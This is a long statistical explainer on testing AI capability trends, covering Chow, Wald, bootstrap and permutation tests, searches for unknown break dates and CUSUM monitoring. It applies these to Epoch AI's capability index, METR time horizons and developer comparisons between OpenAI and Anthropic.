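The Wald test has its own small-sample problem because it treats the estimated variances as exact. Namba (2017), in *Bootstrap Test for a Structural Break under Possible Heteroscedasticity*, simulated groups of 10 and 50 observations. A nominal 5% Wald test rejected a true null hypothesis in 7.5% to 10.6% of the simulations, depending on the variances, and in 9.3% when the variances were equal.

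Namba's remedy is a bootstrap, which estimates the statistic's distribution by repeatedly resampling the data. It draws residuals separately within each group, calculates W from each artificial sample, and takes the share of these values above the real W as the p-value. With this method, the rejection rate was between 4.2% and 5.4%. Satterthwaite's approximation is a simpler correction for a single coefficient. It lowers the degrees of freedom, here from 15 to 10.8, and the 95% interval for the difference in slopes widens slightly, to between −2.3 and 5.1 points a year.

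Exact tests exist but are awkward to use. Jayatissa's test discards residuals from the larger group until the groups match in size, and its result depends on an arbitrary choice in the calculation (Dong, 2004, *Testing for Structural Change in Regression*). Weerahandi's test uses all the data, but it requires numerical integration to average the p-value over the possible divisions of the scatter between the two groups.

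Weighted least squares can pool two developers when one is noisier. It weights each observation by 1/s², so an Anthropic model counts for 44% as much as an OpenAI model. The weighting doesn't change the estimates when each developer has its own line, but it moves a common slope towards that of the steadier developer. The common slope falls from 14.6 to 14.4 points a year, and its standard error from 0.78 to 0.70. This slightly overstates the improvement in precision, because the weights are themselves estimates from eight and seven degrees of freedom.

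Gould's *Pooling data and performing Chow tests in linear regression* shows that weighting for unequal error variance can make little difference when groups are large and nearly equal in size. In an invented dataset with groups of 74 and 71 observations, the residual standard deviations were 15.5 and 6.9. The F statistic for testing equal coefficients was 309 with a common variance and 317 with separate variances. Gould recommends a small-sample correction to the weights when either group is very small, as both groups in this report are.

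The Roy–Zellner test extends the same idea to errors that are also correlated. It transforms the data so that the errors have equal variance and no correlation, then runs an ordinary Chow test on the transformed data. If only the variances differ, the transformation divides each developer's scores, dates and constant by that developer's s. The test statistic is then W divided by the number of coefficients, or 10.4 for a single line. If the errors are correlated, the transformation also requires the whole pattern of correlations, and nineteen models are too few to estimate it.

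### Robust standard errors

Heteroskedasticity-consistent, or robust, standard errors go further and allow every model to have its own error variance. The basic version, HC0, uses each squared residual as the estimate of that model's variance. For one developer's slope it is

SE(b) = √(Σ(t − t̄)²e²) / S

This formula gives OpenAI a standard error of 0.71, lower than the conventional 0.80. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) notes that robust standard errors can be smaller than conventional ones, and that problems can be pronounced even with 50 observations. It describes a rule of thumb from the econometricians Angrist and Pischke, which is to use the larger of the two.

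HC0 is too small partly because of leverage, the pull that an observation has on its own fitted value. For a straight line, leverage is

h = 1/n + (t − t̄)²/S

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the earliest Anthropic model in the data, has a leverage of 0.44. This high leverage pulls the fitted line towards the model's data point, which shrinks its residual. *A Beta-Based Heteroskedasticity-Consistent Covariance Matrix Estimator* (2026) explains that HC0 understates uncertainty because it treats such small residuals as a sign of low error variance. Later versions of the estimator enlarge the squared residuals to compensate.

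| Version | Replaces e² with | Standard error of the difference in slopes |
|---|---|---|
| HC0 | e² | 1.7 |
| HC1 | e² × 19/15 | 2.0 |
| HC2 | e² / (1 − h) | 2.2 |
| HC3 | e² / (1 − h)² | 2.7 |

The choice of version changes the standard error by more than half, although all four lead to the same conclusion. Long and Ervin found that HC0 often gave wrong results in samples of up to 250, while HC3 worked well with as few as 25 observations. The developer data contain fewer than 25.

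Software defaults don't help much. Kranz (2024), in *From Replications to Revelations*, examined 40,571 regressions with robust standard errors from leading economics journals and found that 98.1% used HC1, Stata's default. Tests using HC1 or HC2 with the default degrees of freedom rejected true null hypotheses far too often. MacKinnon, in *Heteroskedasticity-robust tests for structural change*, shows that robust standard errors are easy to build into the Chow test, but Giles and Lieberman call the small-sample performance of these versions rather mixed.

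For two developers with about ten models each, the Wald test with one variance per developer is a better choice than a robust standard error. The Wald test estimates only two variances from the nineteen scores, while a robust standard error in effect estimates a separate variance for each score.

### Where unequal variance comes from in AI scores

Part of the scatter around a trend line is measurement error, which varies a great deal across models in the ECI. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, the 90% interval is 9.3 points wide for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, 10.4 for Claude 2 and 2.8 for o1. GPT-4's measurement variance is therefore about eleven times o1's, so a trend line fitted to both periods should give the older scores less weight. The intervals widen again for the newest models, to 6.4 points for Claude Fable 5.

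Scores near a ceiling add a complication, because they vary less in percentage points but each point corresponds to more capability. Combining the two effects, the error in a capability estimate from a single benchmark is roughly

2w / (α√(μ(1 − μ)))

where μ is the expected score, α is the benchmark's slope and w is its noise level. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 and an assumed noise level of 0.1, the error is 1.9 ECI points at an expected score of 50%, 3.2 at 90% and 9.6 at 99%. Saturated benchmarks therefore look steady in percentages but say little about capability. Epoch AI partly guards against this by including a model only if at least four of its normalised scores are between 10% and 90%.

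Measurement error does not seem to explain why Anthropic's scores scatter more than OpenAI's. Dividing the width of a model's 90% interval by 3.29 gives a rough standard deviation for its measurement error. The average squared standard deviation is 1.8 for OpenAI's ten models and 1.6 for Anthropic's nine, so Anthropic's scores are, if anything, slightly more precise.

It is also odd that OpenAI's average measurement variance, 1.8, is higher than the 1.64 estimated for all of its scatter, which includes measurement error. With ten models this could be chance, but more likely much of the measurement error is shared between models. An error that raises several neighbouring scores together moves the line without adding scatter around it.

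Weighting each score by its published interval alone would therefore be a mistake. GPT-5 has no interval because it is an anchor, so it would receive infinite weight. A sensible analysis also includes the scatter of true capability around the trend in each weight, and treats the shared error separately.

### Errors shared across developers

Every ECI score depends on the same estimated benchmark difficulties and slopes. If the index overestimates a benchmark's difficulty, it tends to overestimate the capability of all models scored on that benchmark, whichever companies made them.

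Some shared errors largely cancel in a comparison of two developers' slopes. Stretching the scale by 10% would raise slopes of 14.05 and 15.45 to 15.46 and 17.00, so the difference would rise only from 1.40 to 1.54, and its ratio to its standard error wouldn't change. The error wouldn't cancel in a forecast, where both developers' expected gains would be 10% too large.

Shared shocks to capability itself have a similar effect. When a technique such as training models to reason spreads to all the major labs, their next models may all land above their trend lines. Suppose, for illustration, that this gives the two estimated slopes a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of their difference falls from 1.69 to 1.29, because the error they share cancels. The standard error of the common slope rises from 0.76 (which allows for separate variances) to 0.93, because the second developer's estimate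 repeats some of the error in the first. Ignoring a positive correlation therefore makes the slope test too cautious and the pooled forecast too confident.

Adding developers doesn't remove this problem. If ten developers had equally precise slopes and every pair of slopes had a correlation of 0.5, averaging the slopes would cut the variance by only 45% compared with using one developer's slope. If the slopes were independent, averaging would cut it by 90%.

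### Errors that persist over time

Errors can also be correlated from one release to the next, which is called serial dependence. This can make a slope look more precise than it is, or make a temporary drift look like a different trend.

Giles and Scott (1991), in *Some Consequences of Using the Chow Test*, measured how badly dependent errors can distort the test when a forecaster splits one history into two periods. They used several sets of explanatory variables, with 90% of each error carrying over to the next. With 20 observations, a nominal 5% Chow test rejected a true null hypothesis 30% to 60% of the time. More data made the problem worse, with rejection rates of 50% to 80% at 60 observations. Errors that carried over for only one period distorted the rejection rate much less.

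In the developer data, the correlation between successive residuals is 0.04 for OpenAI and 0.01 for Anthropic, but these low values are weak evidence that the residuals are independent. With about ten models, the standard error of such a correlation is about 0.3, and fitting a trend line biases the estimate downwards, so a true correlation of 0.5 is quite possible. In a long history, a correlation of that size would make the true standard error of a slope about 1.7 times the usual estimate.

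Standard errors that allow for both unequal variance and serial dependence need long histories. *An Asymptotically F-Distributed Chow Test in the Presence of Heteroscedasticity and Autocorrelation* (2019) reports that even then, the Chow test can reject far too often with the usual chi-square critical values, and derives a version that uses the F distribution instead. For ten unevenly spaced releases, it is more practical to assume several plausible correlations and check whether the conclusion holds under each.

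### A bootstrap that re-estimates the index

The tests so far treat each ECI score as a finished observation. A bootstrap can instead start from the benchmark results, so that errors in the index carry through to the slopes. Epoch AI does something similar for its industry frontier, refitting the trend in each of 500 bootstrap versions of the index. To compare two developers, the steps are:

1. Draw benchmarks at random with replacement, keeping all the scores on each chosen benchmark together, until there are as many as in the original data.
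2. Re-estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from this sample, and rescale them to the ECI's two anchor models. If too few models link the benchmarks, draw again.
3. Apply the rule for choosing frontier models again, because different models may now hold the records.
4. Fit a line to each developer's scores. Multiply its residuals by √(n/(n − 2)), since fitted residuals are on average smaller than the true errors. Then draw n of them with replacement and add them to the fitted line at the original dates.
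5. Refit both lines to these artificial scores and record the difference between their slopes.
6. Repeat the whole procedure at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the recorded differences is the interval.

Steps 1 and 2 preserve the errors that developers share, because each sample changes every model's score together. Step 4 keeps each developer's level of scatter. With the Bayesian version of the ECI, a draw from the posterior distribution can replace steps 1 and 2 if all the scores come from the same draw. Drawing each score separately from its published interval would lose the correlations between scores.

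The interval will be somewhat too wide because the residuals in step 4 already contain some measurement error. Drawing residuals one at a time can also make it too narrow, because this breaks up any serial dependence or shared shocks. The usual remedy is to draw blocks of neighbouring residuals, but nine models provide only four separate blocks of two.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. It rearranges the data in ways that shouldn't matter if the null hypothesis is true, and counts how often the rearranged data give a statistic at least as large as the observed one. With nineteen models, there are 92,378 ways to assign nine of them to Anthropic.

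A permutation test requires exchangeability, which means that every rearrangement must be equally probable under the null hypothesis. Shuffling the developers' names fails this condition because OpenAI's models were released earlier on average. A better approach is to fit parallel lines, shuffle the residuals among the models, add them back to the lines and recalculate the difference in slopes. This is approximately valid if the errors are independent and have the same distribution for both developers. It therefore doesn't solve the problem of unequal variances, although dividing each difference in slopes by a standard error that estimates each developer's variance separately helps in larger samples.

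Using a running maximum also means the residuals are not exchangeable. Each score in the data is higher than the developer's previous one, but shuffling the residuals can produce a "record" lower than the last. To ensure that each record exceeds the previous one, a forecaster has to simulate all of a developer's releases and then select the records.

Pairing releases by date avoids some of these problems. Six OpenAI models in the data came out within three weeks of an Anthropic model, and a technique that had already spread to both companies should affect both models in a pair.

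| OpenAI model | Anthropic model | Days apart | OpenAI's lead (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 5.8 |

OpenAI leads in all six pairs. If both developers were equally likely to lead in each pair, independently of the other pairs, the same developer would lead in all six 2 times in 64, or about 3% of the time. OpenAI's model was the later one in five pairs, but 19 days of progress adds about 0.7 points, too little to reverse any of the leads.

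The same pairs provide almost no information about slopes. A line fitted to the six leads falls by 0.7 points a year, with a standard error of 2.6. The pairs also exclude Claude Fable 5, which accounts for most of the estimated difference in slopes, because no OpenAI model in the data was released close enough to it.

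## Testing for a change in the trend when its date is unknown

A trend line fitted to scores from 2023 to 2026 pools early models with late ones. The Chow test can check whether scores before and after a given date share a trend line, but its usual critical values assume that the forecaster chose the date without looking at the scores. A forecaster who picks the date where the graph seems to turn has in effect tried every date and kept the most striking one, so the test will reject a shared trend line too often.

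### Reasoning and non-reasoning models

Epoch AI's September 2026 table divides frontier models into ten that set a record among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and thirteen that set a record among reasoning models.

| Fit | Models | Slope (points a year) | RSS | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning | 10 | 6.4 | 33.09 | 4.14 |
| Reasoning | 13 | 14.2 | 14.71 | 1.34 |
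| One line for both | 23 | 14.05 | 292.06 | 13.91 |

The Chow test gives

F = [(292.06 − 33.09 − 14.71) / 2] / [(33.09 + 14.71) / 19] = 122.13 / 2.52 = 48.5

The ordinary 5% critical value with 2 and 19 degrees of freedom is 3.52, so the test overwhelmingly rejects a single line.

The slope of the single line does not show this. It is 14.05 points a year, which is close to the reasoning models' own slope only by coincidence. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line. A single line cannot represent that jump, so the jump makes its slope steeper. The average reasoning model scored 19.8 points more than the average non-reasoning model and came out 1.16 years later, a rise of 17 points a year. The single line's slope combines that figure with the slopes within the two groups, which average 10.5 points a year.

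The F of 48.5 should be compared with a threshold higher than 3.52, because Epoch AI drew this division after reasoning models had pulled ahead. The division is also by model type, not by date. Five of the ten non-reasoning models came out after o1-mini, and none of them beat the best reasoning model of the time. The test therefore shows that the two types of model follow different lines, which isn't quite the same as a change in the industry's trend.

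The smaller group's error variance is 3.09 times the larger group's, which makes the ordinary test reject a little too often. With separate variances, the slopes are still 5.9 standard errors apart.

GPT-4 is a bigger problem. The other nine non-reasoning models lie very close to a line that rises by 10.8 points a year, and leaving GPT-4 out reduces the group's RSS from 33.09 to 1.47. Extended back to March 2023, that line gives 116, ten points below GPT-4's score. The non-reasoning group's larger error variance therefore comes from GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 also accounts for much of the apparent acceleration, since the reasoning slope is 2.2 times the non-reasoning slope with it and 1.3 times without it. Without GPT-4, the difference between the slopes is still 3.3 standard errors from zero.

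### Trying every date

The honest way to search for a break is to admit to the search and use a test designed for it. The economist Richard Quandt proposed the statistic in 1960, and Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, studied tests of this kind for a wide class of models. The procedure is:

1. List the possible break dates, leaving out those too close to either end of the data. The usual rule is to leave out 15% of the observations at each end.
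2. Split the data at each date, fit a line to each side and calculate the Chow F.
3. Keep the largest F. Its date is the estimated break date.
4. Compare this F with a critical value calculated for the largest of many F statistics.

Searching for a break across many dates requires a higher critical value than testing one preset date, because each extra date is another chance for random scatter to look like a break. Standard theory doesn't supply this value, because the break date has no meaning if the trend never changed, so econometricians find it by simulation. In a correction to the original table, Andrews (2003) gives 11.72 for two coefficients and 15% trimming, or 5.86 when divided by two to match the scale of the F statistic. The ordinary large-sample value for one preset date is 3.00. A forecaster who searched all the dates but still used 3.00 would find a break about a third of the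 time when the trend had not changed.

Trimming less also raises the critical value, from 5.86 to 6.40 when only 5% is left out at each end. Dates near the ends leave very few observations on one side, and Hansen (2012) warns in *Structural Breaks* that the estimates and tests there will be misleading.

The tabulated values assume a large sample and explanatory variables that fluctuate around a stable level, and a benchmark history has neither. Hansen uses quarterly data on US output from 1960 to 2011 to show how much such assumptions can matter. The largest statistic was 27, and the tables gave it a p-value of 0.008. A bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.106, so the break was no longer significant.

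Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, recommend always using a bootstrap, even when tables of critical values are available. In their bootstrap, the forecaster fits one model to the whole history, multiplies each residual by an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1 (such as 1 or −1 with equal probability), and adds the results to the fitted values to create an artificial history. The forecaster then repeats the whole search for a break on that history. Doing this 400 or 1,000 times gives the distribution of the largest F when there is no break.

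A cruder check needs only a calculator. For two coefficients and ν residual degrees of freedom, the p-value of an ordinary F is

p = (1 + 2F/ν)^(−ν/2)

Multiplying the smallest F-test p-value by the number of dates tried gives an upper limit on the p-value for the whole search. This limit holds in small samples and with a time trend, as long as the errors meet the F-test's usual assumptions.

The search needs a single history sorted by date. In Epoch AI's table, the industry frontier from GPT-4 onwards has eighteen models: the first five non-reasoning models, up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed by all thirteen reasoning models. Requiring at least three models on each side leaves thirteen possible splits.

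| Split after | Release date | F |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 35.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 14.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 3.8 |
| Any later model | March 2025 to February 2026 | below 2.3 |

The largest F is 53.5, far above both 5.86 and the cruder method's critical value of 8.5. The estimated break falls between 20 June and 12 September 2024. No model set a record in those twelve weeks, so the scores can't date the break more precisely.

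But GPT-4 contributes most of this evidence too. Without it, the largest F is 7.1, at the same date. That is above 5.86 but below the cruder critical value, which is now 8.6, so removing one model turns a strong finding into a borderline one.

Break dates can be much less certain than this. In Hansen's output data, the best estimate of the break date was the last quarter of 1980. One method gave a 90% interval of 1979 to 1982, while another, designed to be more reliable for small breaks, gave 1981 to 2011.

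### Jumps, bends and curves

The Chow test lets the level and the slope change together, but a trend can change in other ways. Let τ be the break date, and let H equal 0 before τ and 1 after it.

- Jump: y = a + bt + cH + e
- Bend: y = a + bt + d(t − τ)H + e
- Jump and bend: y = a + bt + cH + d(t − τ)H + e
- Smooth curve: y = a + bt + gt² + e

With a jump, the line moves up once and then continues at its old slope, as it might if a new technique gave every later model the same advantage. With a bend, the slope changes but the line stays continuous, as could happen after a lasting increase in the pace of research. A curve has no break date because its slope changes a little every day.

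Fitting the wrong shape can produce a break that never happened. The scores 0, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36 and 49 in years 0 to 7 follow the smooth curve t². Fitting a separate straight line to each half gives slopes of 3 and 11 and a Chow F of 40, against a critical value of 6.94. The test correctly rejects a single straight line, but the curve doesn't change in any special way at the midpoint.

A simulation in Zivot (2003), *Lectures on Structural Change*, shows the same thing with noisy data. The slope drifted at random throughout the 200 observations, yet the search found a highly significant break at observation 77, with an F-statistic of 113.

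Mistaking a jump for a bend is worse for a forecaster. Suppose the scores in years 0 to 7 are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 and 11, which is a gain of one point a year plus a jump of four points between years 5 and 6. A continuous line fitted with a bend at year 5 has a slope of 1.1 before the bend and 3.2 after it. The F statistic for the change of slope is 12.8, above the critical value of 6.61, so the forecaster would conclude that the pace of progress had nearly tripled and predict a score of 27.6 in year 12. At the true pace, the score would be 16.

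The fits below use real scores from the industry frontier to show how much the choice of shape matters. Each fit again has at least three models on each side of a break.

| Shape | RSS | Estimated date of change |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 166.7 | None |
| Jump | 121.2 | September to December 2024 |
| Smooth curve | 89.3 | None |
| Bend | 33.8 | April 2024 |
| Jump and bend | 19.3 | June to September 2024 |

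The bend comes five months before the first reasoning models. A continuous line can't jump between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, so it has to steepen early. It also ends up too steep, at 16.0 points a year compared with 14.2 when the fit allows a jump, which adds 3.6 points to a two-year forecast. The April date is the earliest that the three-model rule permits. Without the rule, the bend moves to February 2024, before Claude 3 Opus, with only GPT-4 on the early side.

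The jump and bend together fit best, though they also use the most coefficients. Without GPT-4, a change in slope barely improves the fit. Two parallel lines that rise by 14.1 points a year, with a jump of 3.7 points between them, have an RSS of 15.1, and letting the slopes differ lowers it only to 14.7. The four remaining early models span less than four months, which is far too short to establish their slope. The industry frontier alone therefore can't settle whether reasoning models sped up progress or caused a one-time jump, because the answer depends on how much weight a forecaster gives to GPT-4, a single model from March 2023.

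### More than one break

A history can also break several times. The standard method comes from the econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) surveys it. For a given number of breaks, the method chooses the dates that give the lowest total RSS across all segments. A history of T observations contains at most T(T + 1)/2 different segments, or 171 for eighteen models, so an algorithm can fit each segment once and then find the best combination. Checking every combination separately would take too long with many observations.

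To choose the number of breaks, the forecaster tests zero breaks against one, then one against two, and so on, stopping at the first test that does not reject. Boldea and Hall suggest running each test at the 1% level when allowing up to five breaks, which keeps the overall false-rejection rate at 5% or below. For the first test, this raises the tabulated critical value from 5.86 to 7.78.

If a linear trend may have more than one break, the break dates should be estimated together. The alternative is to find the biggest break, split the data there and search each part for more. This works for many regressions, but Casini and Perron report a proof that it can fail for breaks in a linear trend. If there are two breaks, the best single date may not be close to either, even with unlimited data.

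There is little sign of a second break in the industry frontier. Among the thirteen reasoning models, the best split comes after GPT-5 in August 2025, with slopes of 14.0 before and 18.3 after. The F statistic is 3.8, below even the ordinary critical value of 4.26. But with six models on one side and seven on the other, the test could easily miss a moderate acceleration.

### Watching for a break as new models arrive

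These searches work worst on the latest part of a history, which is the part forecasters care about most. The search of the industry frontier requires at least three models on each side of a break, so it can't find one after March 2026. A later break can be found once more models are released, but by then the forecasts will already have gone wrong.

The CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum, follows forecast errors as they arrive. For each new model, the forecaster fits a line to all the earlier ones, predicts the new score and divides the error by its expected size. The running total is

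CUSUM = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ

where each w is one of these scaled errors. If the trend is stable, positive and negative errors mostly cancel. If new models keep landing above the line, the total drifts upwards until it crosses a boundary. For a straight line and n models, the usual 5% boundary starts at 0.948√(n − 2) and widens steadily to three times that. For eighteen models, it goes from 3.8 to 11.4.

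This boundary is meant for testing a history of fixed length once. Monitoring a trend indefinitely requires a wider boundary, because even a stable trend will eventually produce a run of errors in the same direction.

Zivot describes CUSUM as essentially a test for changes in the intercept, so it detects jumps better than bends. After a bend, the first errors are small, and each new model also moves the fitted line towards the new trend. A related test adds up squared errors and can detect a change in the scatter.

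A large jump may be detectable from the first model after it. A line fitted to the five frontier models before o1-mini predicts a score of 129.2 for it. The actual score was 136.6, and the prediction error is 4.8 times its standard error, above the critical value of 3.18. But one model isn't enough to tell whether the trend has jumped or started to bend, or whether that model is an outlier.

### How often an alarm is false

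Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how quickly they could detect an acceleration with their capability scale. In a typical setup, 600 models come out over ten years, and the pace of progress changes at the start of 2027. The difficulty of 30 benchmarks rises steadily over the period. Each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the simulation discards scores near 0% or 100%. The detection method uses only the remaining scores to estimate the models' capabilities. It then fits two line segments to the frontier, with an estimated breakpoint, and reports an acceleration if the second slope exceeds the first by a chosen factor.

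When noise was moderate and every model sped up, the method detected a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months. That is plausible on the ECI scale. If progress rose from 14 to 28 points a year, new models would be 3.5 points above the old trend after three months, about three times the usual scatter of reasoning models.

Noise affected the detection delay most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

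These delays may be optimistic. The simulated trend has a clean bend with no jump, and the formula in the paper's appendix adds random noise to capabilities only before the acceleration. If the simulation code does the same, real accelerations would be harder to detect than the simulated ones.

The method also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. One likely reason is that the rule compares two slopes without accounting for the uncertainty in either. Epoch AI's table has thirteen reasoning records in 21 months, or about two every three months, and a slope based on two or three models can double by chance. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations to investigate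 further.

Bayes' rule shows how much such an alarm should change a forecaster's mind:

P(acceleration given alarm) = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

Here p is the probability of an acceleration before the alarm, d is the chance that a real acceleration triggers one, and f is the false-alarm rate. Suppose that p is 10% and d is 90%. With the average false-alarm rate,

0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 0.09 / 0.432 = 21%

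The alarm doubles the probability of an acceleration, but steady progress is still almost four times as likely. The table below repeats the calculation for other starting probabilities and for the lowest and highest false-alarm rates, keeping d at 90%.

| Probability before the alarm | After, if f is 14% | After, if f is 38% | After, if f is 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 21% | 16% |
| 25% | 68% | 44% | 36% |
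| 50% | 87% | 70% | 63% |

The false-alarm rate would have to be 10% for an alarm to raise the probability of a real acceleration from 10% to 50%. A stricter threshold could achieve that rate, but it would also miss more real accelerations or detect them later.

Under these assumptions, the absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. If the method raises no alarm, the probability of an acceleration falls from 10% to less than 2%. This result assumes that the method detects 90% of accelerations, but it would detect far fewer in the first weeks after a change.

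A second alarm a month later adds little evidence if it comes from nearly the same scores, because the lucky score that caused the first alarm may well cause the second. An alarm based on different tasks adds more. If an independent measure with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the probability that the trend had changed would rise from 21% to 38%.

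## Has the trend in AI capability broken? The competing estimates

Several published analyses report that AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, but not all of them describe the same speedup. Epoch AI dates one to 2024, across the whole industry, and METR dates another to late 2025, at Anthropic.

### Epoch AI's bend in April 2024

Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis used the 17 models that set a record on the ECI between December 2021 and November 2025. It fitted two straight segments that meet at a bend, searching 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put it on 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.85.

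Epoch AI compared the two segments with a single line using two measures that penalise extra coefficients. For n observations and k coefficients, they are

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

and lower is better. (The names stand for the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria.) The table adds two things that the analysis left out: a smooth quadratic curve fitted to the same 17 scores, and the usual small-sample correction to the AIC, which adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1).

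| Shape | k | AIC | BIC | Corrected AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 49.7 |
| Smooth curve | 3 | 46.1 | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Two segments | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 | 46.9 |

The AIC difference of 5.2 converts to an evidence ratio of exp(5.2/2) = 13.5 in favour of two segments over one line. With the correction, the ratio falls to about 4, and the two segments beat the smooth curve by only 1.6. The scores therefore favour some kind of acceleration, but they barely distinguish a sudden bend from a gradual one.

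Epoch AI also resampled the data to see how stable the result was. The two-segment fit had the lower AIC in 90% of 2,000 resampled frontiers and the lower BIC in about 80%. The 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes and from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for the date of the break.

That whole interval is before 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because if capability jumped, a bend fitted to the data would be dated earlier than the jump.

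The early slope is the weakest part of the analysis. Only six of the 17 models came out before the break, and four of those came out within 97 days in late 2021 and early 2022. The scores of these four are very uncertain. For example, the 90% interval for Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG runs from 94 to 127. Epoch AI reports that excluding models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions, but that leaves only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus from before the break.

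### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's April 2026 report compared eight curves by how well they would have predicted later scores, instead of how well they fit the whole history. Epoch fitted each curve to early data, checked its predictions up to six months ahead, and repeated this with each new observation. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which goes to infinity on a finite date. One of the eight used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

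Epoch AI applied these curves to four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, the test of machine-learning tasks.

The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across them, the pair of separate lines gave the best predictions, showing a one-time jump for reasoning models followed by progress two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate.

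WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break could easily go undetected.

The three positive results are less independent than they look. The ECI and the mathematics index both use FrontierMath, and METR's tasks are mostly software. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. These subjects are therefore well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results. Epoch AI warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

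The winning curve also benefits from hindsight. The comparison on the ECI starts with data up to June 2024, three months before any reasoning model came out. A forecaster at that time couldn't have fitted a separate line for reasoning models, or known that one would be needed.

### METR's doubling times

METR's first time-horizon paper, from March 2025, found that the 50% time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter, partly because they cover periods that start later and partly because METR changed its tasks. METR gives the following doubling times, with intervals in brackets where it reports them.

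| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

With a doubling time of 196 days, the time horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year. With 131 days it grows 6.9-fold, and with 89 days 17-fold. At about 4.5 ECI points per doubling, these rates correspond to roughly 8, 13 and 19 points a year, similar to the range of Epoch AI's slopes. The two ranges agree partly because the conversion comes from models that have both scores.

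Doubling times are shorter for later starting dates, as they would be if progress had accelerated. But this comparison doesn't test for an acceleration, because the periods overlap and the estimate since 2024 is based on few models. Epoch AI fitted a break to METR's original series and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, much smaller than the 85% it found on the ECI.

The revised tasks may make the acceleration look stronger than it is. METR couldn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so its revised trend since 2019 keeps their old values. Because the revision lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised those of recent models, combining the old and new values makes progress look slower up to GPT-4 and faster after it.

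The estimated doubling time since 2023 has hardly changed as new models have come out. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reads METR's data file as of October 2026, gives 129 days (interval 104 to 158). But the newest models are close to the limit of what the tasks can measure. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable. People have been timed on only five of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the human times for the rest are estimates.

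METR addressed this limit in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

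### The argument that progress is levelling off

An S-shaped, or sigmoid, curve looks exponential at first, then passes an inflection point and flattens towards a ceiling. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit this shape as well as they fit exponential growth. They used 15 models that were state of the art at release, the latest being GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025, and fitted

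h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where h is the time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling and σ is the logistic function. The inflection point came out at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published the paper.

The mean squared error was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential curve, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But the comparison favours the sigmoid, because Ge and colleagues chose it to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon. Errors on the early models hardly affect the mean squared error when they are measured in minutes. GPT-2's horizon was about 0.04 minutes, so a curve could overstate it a hundredfold and still miss by only 4 minutes. The sigmoid also has three coefficients, while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the curves on the same data they used to fit them.

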